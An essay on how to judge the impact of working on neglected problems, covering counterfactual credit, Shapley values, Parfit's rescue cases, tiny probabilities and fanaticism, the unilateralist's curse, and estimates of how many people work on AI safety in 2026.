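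Some long failures are well documented because the person was already famous. Albert Einstein spent most of the 30 years before his death in 1955 looking for a single theory of gravity and electromagnetism. He had a few assistants, but most leading physicists had moved on to quantum mechanics and thought he was wasting his time. In 1949 he told his friend Max Born that people regarded him as "a sort of petrified object". The problem was important and neglected, and hardly anyone could have been better qualified to work on it. He never found the theory, and he gave little attention to the nuclear forces that other physicists were then discovering.

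Charles Babbage failed even though his ideas were sound. In the 1820s he set out to build a machine to calculate mathematical tables, because errors in the printed ones could mislead navigators. The British government spent about £17,000 on it before giving up in 1842. By then he was designing a much more ambitious machine, which could have carried out any calculation its user programmed. He worked on it, with interruptions, until he died in 1871, but completed only small parts. In 1991 the Science Museum in London finished building one of his simpler calculating engines from his drawings, and it worked. But Babbage left no one who could carry on his work, and the engineers who built the first electronic computers in the 1940s mostly did not use his designs. His decades of effort probably did little, if anything, to make the computer arrive sooner.

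## How much of a joint result is due to one person?

If neither Katalin Karikó nor Drew Weissman could have made their discovery about messenger RNA without the other, then the whole discovery depended on each of them. Giving both full credit seems to count it twice.

Suppose two people produce something worth 100. If the work needs both of them, removing either one leaves nothing, so each has a counterfactual impact of 100 and the two figures add up to 200. If either could have done it alone, removing one changes nothing, so each has a counterfactual impact of 0, even though together they produced 100.

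The counterfactual impacts of people who act together can add up to more than their joint impact, so they shouldn't be summed. *The counterfactual impact of agents acting in concert*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of Victoria, a donor who learns about effective altruism from Giving What We Can, finds good charities through Animal Charity Evaluators, and gives them $1 million. If she would have given nothing useful if either organisation had been missing, then she and the two organisations each have a counterfactual impact of $1 million. We get each figure by removing one party and leaving the other two in place. To find their joint impact, we remove all three at once. The charities then lose $1 million, rather than the $3 million we would get by adding the figures.

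The same thing happens in votes. In an example from *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time*, a debater wins by two judges to one, so she and the two judges who voted for her are each responsible for the whole victory. If the third judge had also voted for her, no single judge would have made a difference.

### Parfit's miners

The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that people make bad choices when they avoid these sums by dividing the result equally, so that two people who produce 100 are each credited with 50. He called this the share-of-the-total view.

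In Derek Parfit's example, a hundred miners are trapped in a shaft with floodwater rising. Four people can raise the lift by standing on a platform, and five are available. One of the five could instead save ten other people elsewhere by herself. If she is one of four on the platform, her share of the rescue is 25 lives, and if all five go it is 20. Both are more than ten, so on the share-of-the-total view she should go to the miners. But the other four would save the miners without her, so 100 people survive if she joins them and 110 if she goes elsewhere.

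Parfit tried to repair the view by subtracting from a person's share whatever her joining takes from the shares of others. When a fifth rescuer joins, the shares of the other four fall from 25 to 20, a total loss of 20. Subtracting this from her own share of 20 leaves nothing, so she should save the ten people instead. This is the right answer, but the repaired view fails if only four people are available, all four are needed, and one of them could save fifty people elsewhere. Her share of the miners is 25, and her joining doesn't reduce anyone else's share. Since 25 is less than 50, on this view she should leave, and the hundred miners would die.

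To get this case right, she must also count the 75 lives that she adds to the other three people's shares. Each person's total is then 100, so the 100 lives are no longer divided among the four people. Parfit concluded that the act that benefits people most is the one that results in the greatest total benefit, however many others helped to cause it.

Parfit accepted an odd consequence of his definition of benefit. Suppose someone can save either one man's life or another man's arm. If she doesn't save the life, somebody else certainly will, but nobody else can save the arm. By this definition, she doesn't benefit the first man by saving his life, and she ought to save the arm. A surgeon is in much the same position if an equally good colleague would have filled her post.

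### When nobody could have changed the result

Parfit's definition seems to excuse some people too easily. If two gunmen shoot a man at the same moment and either bullet would have killed him, neither gunman made a difference, so by this definition neither harmed him. Philosophers call such a result overdetermined. Parfit kept his definition but said that an act can be wrong, even if it harms no one by itself, because it is one of a set of acts that together harm someone. Likewise, a person may have a duty to do something that makes no difference by itself if it is one of a set of acts that together help people.

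Parfit defined the set as the smallest group of people such that, if they had all acted differently, the harm or benefit would not have occurred. Both gunmen belong to it, but Fred Astaire, his example of an uninvolved person, does not. This definition does not pick out a single group when five people stand on a platform that needs four, because any two of them could have prevented the rescue by staying away, and there are ten such pairs.

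For cases like this, Parfit relied on what people know when they act. He imagined a thousand people who each pour a pint of water into a cart for a thousand wounded men in a desert. The cart is full when one more person arrives with a pint. If he pours it in, a pint overflows, and the men would have had just as much water if any one of the 1,001 people had not contributed. The others still had good reason to pour because they didn't know he was coming, but he has none because he can see that the cart is full. Parfit's rule is that nobody has a moral reason to join a group that she believes is already large enough, or would be too large if she joined.

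Two scientists who solve the same problem without knowing of each other's work may both look unnecessary afterwards, but each may have been right to work on it, given what they knew. A biologist who is choosing a problem usually can't see how much others are contributing to it. She has to estimate the chance that they will solve it without her, and how much later they would do so.

Other philosophers have criticised Parfit's appeal to sets of acts. According to *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics* (2004), Frank Jackson argued that consequentialists can still judge each act by its own effects. Ben Eggleston thought Parfit's position made mere participation matter morally, which is inconsistent with Parfit's reasons for sending the fifth rescuer away from the miners. The rule about groups that are too large answers part of this objection, but Parfit stated it only for benefits. A matching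 rule for harms would excuse each gunman who knew the other was about to shoot. Participation therefore seems to count when people do harm but not when they do good. Many people would accept this difference, though it is hard to justify if only outcomes matter.

### The Shapley value

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a more careful way to divide a joint result. Imagine that the participants arrive one at a time, in random order, and credit each with the amount by which the total rises when she arrives. Her Shapley value is the average of this amount over every possible order. With n participants there are n! orders (n × (n − 1) × … × 1), so

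Shapley value = (sum of her contributions in all the orders) ÷ n!

Côté and Steuwer (2022), in *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism*, use the example of a farmer and her wife who can only just lift a heavy rock together. Whoever arrives second seems responsible for the whole lift, and averaging over the two possible orders of arrival gives each half the credit.

The results are less obvious when some participants can replace each other. Suppose a researcher can produce something worth 60 with a grant from either of two funders, A and B, and a second grant adds nothing.

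| Order of arrival | Researcher | Funder A | Funder B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher, A, B | 0 | 60 | 0 |
| Researcher, B, A | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| A, researcher, B | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| A, B, researcher | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| B, researcher, A | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| B, A, researcher | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 40 | 10 | 10 |
| Counterfactual impact | 60 | 0 | 0 |

The Shapley values and the counterfactual impacts both add up to 60, but for the counterfactual impacts this is a coincidence. If funder B did not exist, the researcher and funder A would each have a counterfactual impact of 60, for a total of 120, and a Shapley value of 30, for a total of 60.

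In *Shapley values*, Sempere (2019) recommended that effective altruists use this measure instead of counterfactual impact. He pointed out that it is the only measure with all four of these attractive properties. The shares always add up to the total, interchangeable people get equal shares, and someone who would add nothing to any group gets nothing. If two projects are counted together, each person's share is the sum of her shares in the two. Under this measure, Newton and Leibniz each get half the credit for calculus, although either of them alone would have given it to the world.

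Sempere also applied the measure to hiring. If an organisation creates one post and has several equally good applicants with nothing else to do, each applicant has a counterfactual impact of zero. With n applicants, the organisation's Shapley value is n/(n + 1) of what the post produces, and the applicants share the rest equally. For a post that produces 100, the organisation gets 75 if there are three applicants and 87.5 if there are seven. Sempere gives 85.7 for seven, which is the figure for six.

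### Does a fair share tell anyone what to do?

Sempere's main argument was that people who each maximise their own counterfactual impact can end up with a worse total result. Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. They can jointly fund a $2,000 project worth 15, or each can fund a separate $1,000 project worth 10. If they fund the joint project, each has a counterfactual impact of 15 rather than 10, but the total value is 15 rather than 20. Each person's Shapley value is 7.5 for the joint project and 10 for a separate one, so choosing by Shapley value leads to the better plan.

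This problem is real but smaller than it looks. If Alice expects Bob to fund a separate project, paying half the cost of the joint one achieves nothing, so counterfactual reasoning leads her to fund a separate project too. She goes wrong only if she already expects him to pay for half of the joint project. Even then, she could talk to Bob and gain 5 by changing both their plans, as a defender of counterfactual impact argued in the comments on *The counterfactual impact of agents acting in concert*. Parfit had similarly argued that someone who has done the best she could alone may still have acted wrongly if she could have persuaded a group to do something better.

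Toby Ord objected that Shapley values go wrong when other people have already decided. Suppose Bob has paid his half and can't take it back. Alice can then create 15 with her $1,000 by completing the joint project, or 10 by funding a separate one. Her Shapley value is 7.5 for the joint project and 10 for the separate one, so relying on it would lead her to choose the worse option. Ord suggested treating settled decisions as part of the background and using Shapley values only for decisions that are still open. Sempere (2020), in *Shapley Values II*, replied that this would let other donors manipulate Alice. Bob could commit early to a project he likes, knowing that she would then complete it. That is a good reason for a large foundation, which deals with the same donors every year, to be known for refusing to complete projects in such cases. The risk of manipulation matters less to someone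 making a single career choice that few people will notice.

Sempere also argued that Shapley values handle Parfit's rescues correctly if they include what each person could have done elsewhere. In the case with five rescuers, his method gives the fifth a Shapley value of 28 lives if she goes to save the ten, and 26 if she joins the others. This ranking is right, but the gap of 2 is only the ten extra lives divided among five people. Anyone who can do the calculation must already know that 110 people survive in one case and 100 in the other. If she compares only her shares of the two rescues, she again gets the wrong ranking, with 20 lives for joining the others and 10 for saving the ten.

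*Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* argues that each of the main western COVID-19 vaccines looks almost worthless by the counterfactual measure, because the others would have arrived anyway. It originally called the Shapley value "indisputably correct" for cases of cooperation. One reader disputed this with an example in which three teams could each spend 2 trying to make a vaccine. Each team has an independent 50 per cent chance of success, and having at least one vaccine is worth 8.

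| Teams that try | Chance of at least one vaccine | Expected value after costs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2 |
| 2 | 75% | 2 |
| 3 | 87.5% | 1 |

If all three try, each has a Shapley value of one third. A team that takes part whenever its Shapley value is positive will therefore join, even if the other two are already working. But a third team adds only 1 and costs 2, so its counterfactual impact is −1 and it should stay out. The post's author eventually agreed that Shapley values were the wrong tool.

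Counterfactual reasoning can fail here as well. If each team assumes the other two will try, all three stay out and nobody makes a vaccine, much as in the volunteer's dilemma. The teams can avoid both mistakes by agreeing in advance that one or two of them will try. They need only the last column of the table to do this.

Engineers face a similar choice when they program each machine in a group to raise its own score. *Distributed control and game design* (2019) finds that, among the scoring rules it considers, only Shapley shares always add up to the total. But *Potential Games are Necessary to Ensure Pure Nash Equilibria in Cost Sharing* (2014) points out an advantage of scoring each machine by its marginal contribution, the total with the machine minus the total without it. Under this rule, when one machine changes what it does, its score changes by exactly as much as the total. So if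 the group has reached the best possible result, no machine can raise its score by changing alone. The same can be true of a worse result, as when Alice and Bob both fund the joint project.

Shapley shares don't guarantee a good result either. Sempere claimed that people who each maximise their Shapley value per dollar will together do the most good, but he gave only an informal proof. *Compensation Design* (2026) shows that if participants have private costs and the budget is limited, payments based on Shapley values may leave no stable arrangement, because someone always gains by switching. That result concerns paid participants rather than altruists, so it doesn't refute Sempere's claim, but it is a reason to doubt that the claim holds in general.

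### Which measure to use

The biologist with two job offers should use counterfactual impact, since most of the other people who affect the outcome will not change their plans because of her. If her choice will influence others, she should include their reactions. For example, if a foundation will pay for a laboratory only if she joins, her impact includes the good its money does there, minus the good it would have done elsewhere.

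A group that plans together should compare the total results of its possible plans. This is often easier in a small field than in cancer research, because twenty people can discuss who should do what. They may still want Shapley values afterwards to divide a prize or the costs, but the measure has flaws even for that purpose. Suppose two organisations are both necessary to a project worth 30, so each gets 15. If one splits into two necessary parts, each of the three gets 10, and the split has raised that organisation's total from 15 to 20. Sempere also describes a man who hears about a project and phones a friend, who then provides all the money and does all the work. The caller gets half the credit if the project needed the phone call.

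The calculation also requires a figure for what every possible group of participants would have achieved. Three people can form seven groups, but twenty can form more than a million. Côté and Steuwer think donors rarely have this information. For example, a campaign against a harmful custom may achieve little until enough families abandon the custom, and nobody knows beforehand how many must do so.

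Charities and the organisations that advise donors have a different problem, because other people add up their claims. *Triple counting impact in EA* (Joey, 2018) gives the example of a donor who donates $1,000 after contact with four organisations, each of which spent $500 on recruiting or advising such people. Each reports that it raised $2 for every $1 it spent, although together they spent $2,000 to raise $1,000. If all four were necessary for the donation, each has stated its own counterfactual impact correctly, but anyone who adds up their reports will conclude that they raised $4,000.

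A donor can make a mistake even if she doesn't add up different people's impacts. In an example from the comments on Joey's post, GiveWell spends $6 on research, another organisation spends $6 on publicising it, and together they raise $10. Neither would raise anything without the other. If GiveWell will do the research anyway, paying $6 for the publicity is worthwhile. But if GiveWell will do the research only when somebody pays for the publicity, the donor's $6 leads to $12 of total spending, which raises only $10. She should then fund neither the research nor the publicity, unless GiveWell's $6 would otherwise have done little good.

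The overlap is usually smaller than in these examples, because few organisations are indispensable. In the same comments, 80,000 Hours said that it rarely claims more than 30 per cent of the impact when someone it has advised changes career. It usually assumes that the person would have made the same change anyway, between six months and four years later. One grant-maker asked campaigning groups how much credit they deserved for a new policy, but didn't know how to interpret answers such as "40%". The grant-maker found it more useful to ask the groups when the policy would have passed without them.

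## Is a small or uncertain chance of helping a good enough reason?

Anyone who takes up a grand challenge most likely won't change the outcome. In the deadline model, a year's work in a field of 1,000 people had a 1 in 50,000 chance of doing so. Proponents reply that people should judge such work by its expected value, which is the sum of the value of each possible result multiplied by its probability. If 8 billion lives depend on the outcome, a 1 in 50,000 chance of saving them has an expected value of 160,000 lives saved.

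The numbers become much larger if they include people not yet born. The philosopher Nick Bostrom supposed in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) that the Earth will stay habitable for another billion years and can support a billion people at a time. That leaves room for at least 10^16 lives of normal length. Lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would then be worth 100 million lives.

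Bostrom also considered a future in which computers run the equivalent of 10^52 human lives. He wrote that even if this estimate has only a 1 per cent chance of being right, reducing existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives. That is 10^20 lives, but multiplying his figures gives 10^30. An error of a factor of ten billion makes no difference to his conclusion, which is a reason to be uneasy about this kind of calculation.

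In *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, David Thorstad argues that such estimates are inflated, and begins with cumulative risk. Preventing extinction in this century gives humanity a billion years only if it also survives every later century. If the risk is 1 per cent in each century, humanity lasts another 100 centuries on average, which is enough for about 10^11 lives. Reducing extinction risk by Bostrom's millionth of a percentage point is then worth 1,000 lives instead of 100 million.

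### Is it like voting?

People accept small chances of making a difference when they vote. In a 2010 comment on GiveWell's *Singularity Summit*, the philosopher Nick Beckstead noted that a voter in some American swing states has about a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding a presidential election. Voting can still be reasonable because the result affects so many people. He thought it could likewise be reasonable to pay for a 1 in 10 million chance of lowering existential risk by one percentage point. Counting only people alive at the time, a one-point reduction was worth 70 million lives, so the expected gain from that chance was seven lives. He found it plausible that a lifetime of well-chosen donations could buy such a chance.

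Beckstead conceded that the comparison is imperfect, since many other people will vote but few will work on existential risk. A voter's chance of changing the result is also easier to estimate, because researchers can use polls and past elections, whereas nobody has a record of how often projects to prevent extinction succeed.

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell, replied that he would pay to avert a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion deaths if he had high confidence in the numbers. He objected to cases that resemble "Pascal's mugging", in which a stranger threatens to harm an enormous number of people by magic unless the victim gives him a few dollars. However sceptical the victim is, the stranger can always name a number large enough to make paying look worthwhile. Karnofsky said he could not comfortably put the Singularity Institute's chance of success above any particular figure.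 Beckstead thought people could often be confident that a probability was above some threshold, for example one in a million, even if they couldn't give an exact figure.

### Should we take a rough estimate at face value?

In GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), Karnofsky argued that people should adjust rough estimates towards what they would have expected beforehand, which statisticians call a prior. He gave the example of a beer-ranking website that adds ten imaginary average reviews of 3.66 to each beer's real ones. A beer with three five-star reviews therefore scores only 3.97, while one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 scores 4.70.

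For charities, he proposed a formula in which both the prior and the error in the estimate follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). Let the prior have mean m and standard deviation s, and let the estimate be x, with an error whose standard deviation is e. Then

adjusted estimate = (m/s² + x/e²) ÷ (1/s² + 1/e²)

Suppose a person's past experience of doing good gives a prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and somebody estimates the value of a new project at 100.

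| Standard deviation of the error | Adjusted estimate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50 |
| 10 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 0.01 |

With an error of 10, an estimate of 100 shrinks to about 1. If the error is as large as the estimate, the formula becomes x ÷ (x² + 1), so an estimate of 1,000 counts for less than an estimate of 100. Karnofsky thought this was the right way to treat the mugger, whose threat becomes less credible as it gets more extravagant.

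The result depends heavily on the prior. If its standard deviation is 10 instead of 1, the estimate with an error of 10 shrinks only to 50. Toby Ord, commenting on the post, agreed that people should adjust their estimates but objected to using a normal prior for cases like the mugger's. Karnofsky's formula also works with logarithms, which suit projects whose value varies by powers of ten. Suppose the prior is centred on an ordinary project, with a standard deviation of one power of ten, and somebody estimates that a new project is a million times as good, with an error of two powers of ten. The adjusted estimate is 10^1.2, or about 16 times as good as an ordinary project, which could still justify changing careers.

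Choosing the neglected problem that looks best makes it more likely that its promise is overestimated. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* explains that the option with the highest estimate usually turns out worse than predicted, even if the estimates are unbiased. If ten problems are equally promising and the estimates' errors have a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate will be about 1.5 too high on average. The biologist with two job offers should therefore discount the estimate for the small group more than the one for the cancer institute, whose field has a measured record.

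### The dispute over the Singularity Institute

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Karnofsky explained why GiveWell would not recommend donating to Yudkowsky's institute. Supporters had often told him its goal was so important that even a tiny chance of success would justify a donation. He considered this a form of Pascal's mugging, and pointed out that the institute's leading figures, including Yudkowsky, rejected the argument too.

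His other criticisms concerned the organisation. He thought that its arguments were vague, that it had few impressive endorsements, and that it had avoided tests of its abilities. In 2009 it had lost about $119,000 to theft, from a budget of $541,000. He also argued that a donor shouldn't support an organisation merely because it was the only one working on her cause, because she could save the money until a better one appeared.

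Muehlhauser (2012), replying for the institute in *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute*, agreed that many of its arguments were unclear and that its leaders had often managed it badly, but said it now had much better financial controls. He thought reforming the institute would be easier than replacing it, because it already had donors, supporters and experience of an unusual kind of work. On Pascal's mugging, he wrote that "the probability of a large impact is not tiny", though he gave no figure. He and Karnofsky therefore disagreed about how likely the institute was to succeed, and neither relied on the claim that any chance of success, however small, would be enough.

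Four years later, in *Three Key Issues I’ve Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) explained how he came to advocate work on AI risk. He had originally guessed that the relevant experts had good reasons for not worrying. After getting to know AI researchers better, he concluded that no established field had the relevant expertise. He had also learned from the history of philanthropy about many people who seemed to have done a great deal of good mainly by reasoning, without being able to test their ideas as they went along. He later joined Anthropic, according to 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. His change of mind is consistent with his formula, which lets a person give an estimate more weight as the evidence for it improves.

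### Can a chance be too small to count?

Philosophers disagree about what to do when the probability really is tiny. Hayden Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* defends the view that, for any probability above zero and any modest gain, there is a finite prize large enough that a chance of winning it at that probability is better than getting the modest gain for certain.

In Wilkinson's example, a donor can spend $2,000 either on preventing one death from malaria for certain or on research into running minds on an exotic form of matter in the distant future. The research might have a 1 in 10^100 chance of leading to infinitely many blissful lives, so expected value theory favours it. Wilkinson admits that this seems wrong to him too, but he thinks the alternatives are worse.

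One of his arguments, taken from Beckstead, starts with a choice between saving one life for certain and a 99.9999 per cent chance of saving ten billion lives. Most people would prefer the second option. They should then also accept another very small reduction in the probability in return for vastly more lives, and so on. After about 14 million such trades, the chance of saving anyone is below one in a million. Someone who made every trade must, if her preferences are consistent, prefer this last gamble to saving one life for certain. To avoid that conclusion, she must refuse at least one trade, no matter how many more lives it offers for a tiny loss of probability.

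Wilkinson accepts that some readers would rather refuse a trade than become fanatics, so he adds other arguments. He thinks that anyone who rejects fanaticism must let her choice depend on remote events that she can't affect. Suppose she avoids fanaticism by giving each extra good life less weight when the world has already contained many. She may then have to find out how many ancient Egyptians lived well before she can choose between the two charities. He later defended this argument against critics in *Egyptology and Fanaticism*.

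Bradley Monton's *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019) instead recommends treating very small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake. People often argue that maximizing expected value gives the best results in the long run. Monton answers that each of us lives only once and will not face the same long shot often enough for it to succeed. Wilkinson grants that this has some force when only a person's own life is at stake. But he argues that how well the world goes depends on the choices of countless people, and that some of their long shots will succeed.

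Wilkinson's reply is convincing for a 1 in 50,000 chance. If 50,000 people each take an independent chance of that size, we should expect about one success. But people working in the same field may all fail together if its whole approach is mistaken. For a 1 in 10^100 chance, the reply requires far more people than will ever live on Earth, though Wilkinson thinks the universe may well contain infinitely many.

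Ignoring small probabilities also causes trouble in ordinary life. *Most\* small probabilities aren't pascalian* estimates that crossing a British road without looking carries about an 8 in a million risk of injury. Someone who took that risk once a day for 60 years would have about a 16 per cent chance of being injured. Whether a probability counts as small also depends on how we describe the risk. *Pascal's mugging*, an Effective Altruism Forum wiki article, points out that a 1 in 100 risk of extinction per century is also a 1 in 5.2 billion risk per minute. Cibinel (2023), in *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting*, argues that any precise rule for ignoring small probabilities leads either back to fanatical choices or to circular preferences.

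Relying on fanaticism also creates a problem for people who want to prevent extinction. Jacob Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* argues that fanaticism would require us to spend all our effort on tiny chances of infinite value. A consistent fanatic might then abandon pandemic research to pursue the exotic matter.

A person choosing a career can usually avoid this dispute. In *Tiny probabilities of vast utilities*, Kokotajlo (2018) finds it hard to reject mainstream projects for the long-term future for reasons that don't also count against voting or wearing a seatbelt. He also thinks it naive to say that preventing extinction should come first even at a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of success. The biologist doesn't need to be a fanatic to act on a chance that she has good reason to think is about 1 in 50,000. But if she has no idea whether it is 1 in 50,000 or 1 in 50 trillion, she needs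 better evidence more than a theory of tiny probabilities.

### How far ahead can we predict our effects?

Bostrom's figures also depend on whether people can predict what their actions will do in the distant future. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Christian Tarsney asks whether, as we look further ahead, the future's importance grows faster than our ability to predictably influence it shrinks. He is pessimistic about prediction because experts' political forecasts are often little better than chance, and he finds hardly any cases of people correctly predicting the effects of their actions centuries ahead.

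Tarsney considers attempts to put the world into a lasting better state, such as survival instead of extinction. He compares two models of the future. In one, humanity stays on Earth and eventually stops growing. In the other, it spreads through space in every direction, so the value of civilisation grows with the cube of time.

A simplified calculation shows why the choice of model matters. Suppose that each year there is a probability r that some event cancels the benefit, for instance because humanity dies out anyway. If the benefit is worth the same amount every year, its expected total is proportional to 1/r, and halving r doubles it. If its yearly value grows with the cube of time, the expected total is proportional to 1/r^4, and halving r multiplies it by 16. Even a small probability that humanity spreads through space and becomes very hard to destroy can therefore account for most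 of the expected total.

Tarsney concludes that the case for focusing on the distant future looks robust for someone who simply maximises expected value and doesn't mind relying on tiny probabilities of astronomical gains. He also concludes that, on some plausible views of the world, the case depends on those probabilities. Wilkinson raises a more basic problem in a later paper, *The Unexpected Value of the Future*. He argues that our evidence may leave the future's expected value undefined, in which case expected value theory alone cannot rank any real option above another.

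The argument for working on neglected problems does not have to rely on benefits in the distant future. The 160,000 people saved in the deadline example are all alive today, and that estimate requires predictions over decades instead of millions of years.

### What if the work does harm?

The work could make the problem worse, not just achieve nothing, and a person may not know whether it is more likely to help or harm. Philosophers call this difficulty cluelessness.

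In 2000 James Lenman gave the example of a bandit in ancient Germany who spares a pregnant woman. The act seems plainly good, but she turns out to be a distant ancestor of Adolf Hitler. Lenman argued that nearly all the consequences of our actions are hidden from us in this way, so consequences can't be our main guide to right and wrong.

Hilary Greaves replied in 2016 that many such cases don't pose a problem. Helping someone across a road may change who is born centuries later, but we have no more reason to expect a tyrant than a great doctor, so these possibilities cancel out. She was more worried about cases where we have specific reasons to expect both good and bad long-term effects and can't tell which are stronger. Saving children's lives, for example, changes the size of future populations, and people disagree about whether that is good.

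Work on a neglected danger often has a small chance of preventing a catastrophe and a similar chance of causing one. Suppose that a year of work has a 1 in 50,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe that would kill 8 billion people, and a 1 in 60,000 chance of causing one. The difference is 1 in 300,000, so the work saves about 27,000 lives in expectation. If the chance of causing a catastrophe is instead 1 in 45,000, the work causes about 18,000 deaths in expectation. Nobody can estimate such probabilities accurately enough to tell these two cases apart.

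Karnofsky made a criticism of this kind in 2012. He thought the Singularity Institute's work would probably have no effect, but that if it had any, it would raise the risk of extinction. He expected advanced AI to be much safer if it were a tool like Google Maps, which suggests a route and leaves the driver to decide, but he thought the institute was encouraging people to build "agents", systems that act on their own to achieve a goal. Muehlhauser replied that tools had hidden dangers too, and that even if six teams were careful enough to build only tools, a seventh could still build an agent. Both men thought AI might be extremely dangerous, but they disagreed about whether the main group working on the danger was reducing it or adding to it.

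### The unilateralist's curse

A harmful step becomes more likely when several people can each take it without the others' consent. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show that this can happen even if everyone means well. Suppose N people independently judge whether a step would do good, and each acts if she thinks it would. If the step is in fact harmful and each person has a probability p of wrongly judging it good, then

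chance that someone takes the step = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If each person independently has a 5 per cent chance of mistaking a harmful project for a good one, the chance that at least one of them does so is 14 per cent with three people, 40 per cent with ten and 92 per cent with 50. When anyone can go ahead alone, the most optimistic person's judgement decides the outcome for everyone. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) describes a similar problem in auctions, the "winner's curse", in which the winner may have paid too much, since everyone else thought the item was worth less.

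In 1859, for example, many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia, but it took only one landowner, Thomas Austin, to do it. He reportedly said that a few rabbits could do little harm. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

A single mistake can do more damage in a small field, although the formula alone implies that large fields are at greater risk because more people could make the mistake. If a cancer laboratory follows a bad idea, it mostly wastes its own grant, and regulators can stop the idea from reaching patients. In a field of ten people, one reckless public claim may affect how outsiders see the subject for years. If one person persuades her nine colleagues to spend two years on a useless method, the field loses 18 person-years, nearly all the work it could have done in that time. A small field may also have no journal or regulator to stop her.

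Someone who wants to take a step that nobody else has taken should first find out whether the others overlooked it or rejected it, just as she would when choosing a problem. If nine equally well-informed people thought the step would do harm, she is probably wrong to think it would help.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies, beginning with sharing information and reasoning with the other people who could act. If those people can't talk to each other, each can demand stronger evidence before acting. In one of the paper's examples, the values of possible steps and the errors in people's judgements both have a standard deviation of 1. If only one person can act, she should do so when her estimate is above zero. If two people can act, each should require an estimate above 0.54, and if four can, above 1.

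People can also keep their own opinions but let the group decide, by following existing laws and customs or by taking a majority vote. If ten people each have a 5 per cent chance of being wrong, the chance that at least six of them are wrong is about 3 in a million. This assumes that their errors are independent, which is doubtful in a small field where everyone has learned from the same few people. If a vote is impossible, each person can try to predict the result. In 1974 American biologists agreed to pause some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and the next year a conference at Asilomar in California set guidelines for the work.

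One objection is that much progress has come from people who ignored the majority. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked secret documents about the Vietnam War although most of his colleagues with access to them presumably thought leaking them was wrong. They reply that we may remember such people's successes more readily than their failures. They also accept that where people already defer too much, more deference would make things worse. The LessWrong post *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* goes further in defending people who act alone.

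The objection is strongest for work that harms nobody if it fails. If Karikó had needed a majority of grant reviewers to agree with her, she might have given up working on messenger RNA, yet if she had been wrong, the main harm would have been to her own career. A researcher in a neglected field can reasonably rely on her own judgement when choosing a topic or trying an unpopular method. She should consult her colleagues before publishing a dangerous technique or starting a public campaign in the field's name, because the result will affect everyone else.

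## Does the argument still hold for AI safety in 2026?

Yudkowsky was right when he told his audience in 2007 that almost no one was paying serious attention to the danger from advanced AI. It is no longer true that practically no one is working on it. About 400 people worked full-time on AI safety by 2022, and about 1,100 by 2025. Of those 1,100, about 600 did technical research and 500 worked on policy, advocacy and similar areas.

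The 2025 figure comes from a list of about 115 organisations, with a rough estimate of the relevant staff at each. A researcher at Stuart Russell's centre in Berkeley objected that such a list leaves out academics and company researchers who do the same work under another name, as well as many Chinese groups. He also counted about 18 technical staff at his centre, where the list has 10. If the list understates every technical group to the same degree, the total of 600 technical staff should be nearly 1,100. The list also overcounts some groups. For example, it includes 25 people at a Cambridge centre where, according to someone who works there, perhaps a quarter of the research concerns the most advanced systems.

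*Safety Research & Resources* quotes a broader estimate by 80,000 Hours that "several thousand people" work on major AI risks, including those at universities and large AI companies. The same page puts the field's growth at 25 per cent a year, which would take the narrower count to nearly 1,400 in 2026.

Counts of safety staff inside the companies are the least certain. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, guessed that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight, which would mean a few hundred. The 2025 list has 40 technical safety staff at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. It describes Anthropic's 40 as working on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, so it probably leaves out other safety teams there. Anthropic now has more than 5,000 employees, according to Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's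 culture clash*, so even if the true number of safety staff were ten times higher, they would be a small part of the company.

Money is easier to compare. Between 30 and 60 grant-makers worldwide fund AI safety, together giving hundreds of millions of dollars a year, probably more than half of it from Coefficient Giving. If the total is $300 million, another $1 million would increase it by 0.33 per cent, compared with 0.01 per cent for the $10 billion a year that goes to cancer research. Neither total includes what companies spend on their own research.

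### Which comparison does the argument need?

People who think AI safety is still neglected often compare it with the effort to make AI more capable. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, estimates that about 519,000 people in the United States were developing AI systems in March 2026. That is about 470 times the number of people on the 2025 safety list, which covers the whole world.

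This ratio is a poor measure of neglect. CSET counts everyone who designs, trains, fine-tunes, scales or deploys AI systems, and most of them probably have nothing to do with the few models that worry safety researchers. More importantly, the argument from crowding compares what a newcomer would add in safety research with what she would add in the other field she might enter, and doesn't use this ratio.

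If the other field is cancer research with 100,000 people, and k is the same in both, the logarithmic model gives these results.

| People working on AI safety | How many times more a newcomer adds there than in cancer research |
|---|---|
| 5 (a guess for the early 2000s) | 20,000 |
| 400 (2022) | 250 |
| 1,100 (2025) | 91 |
| 4,000 (one reading of "several thousand") | 25 |

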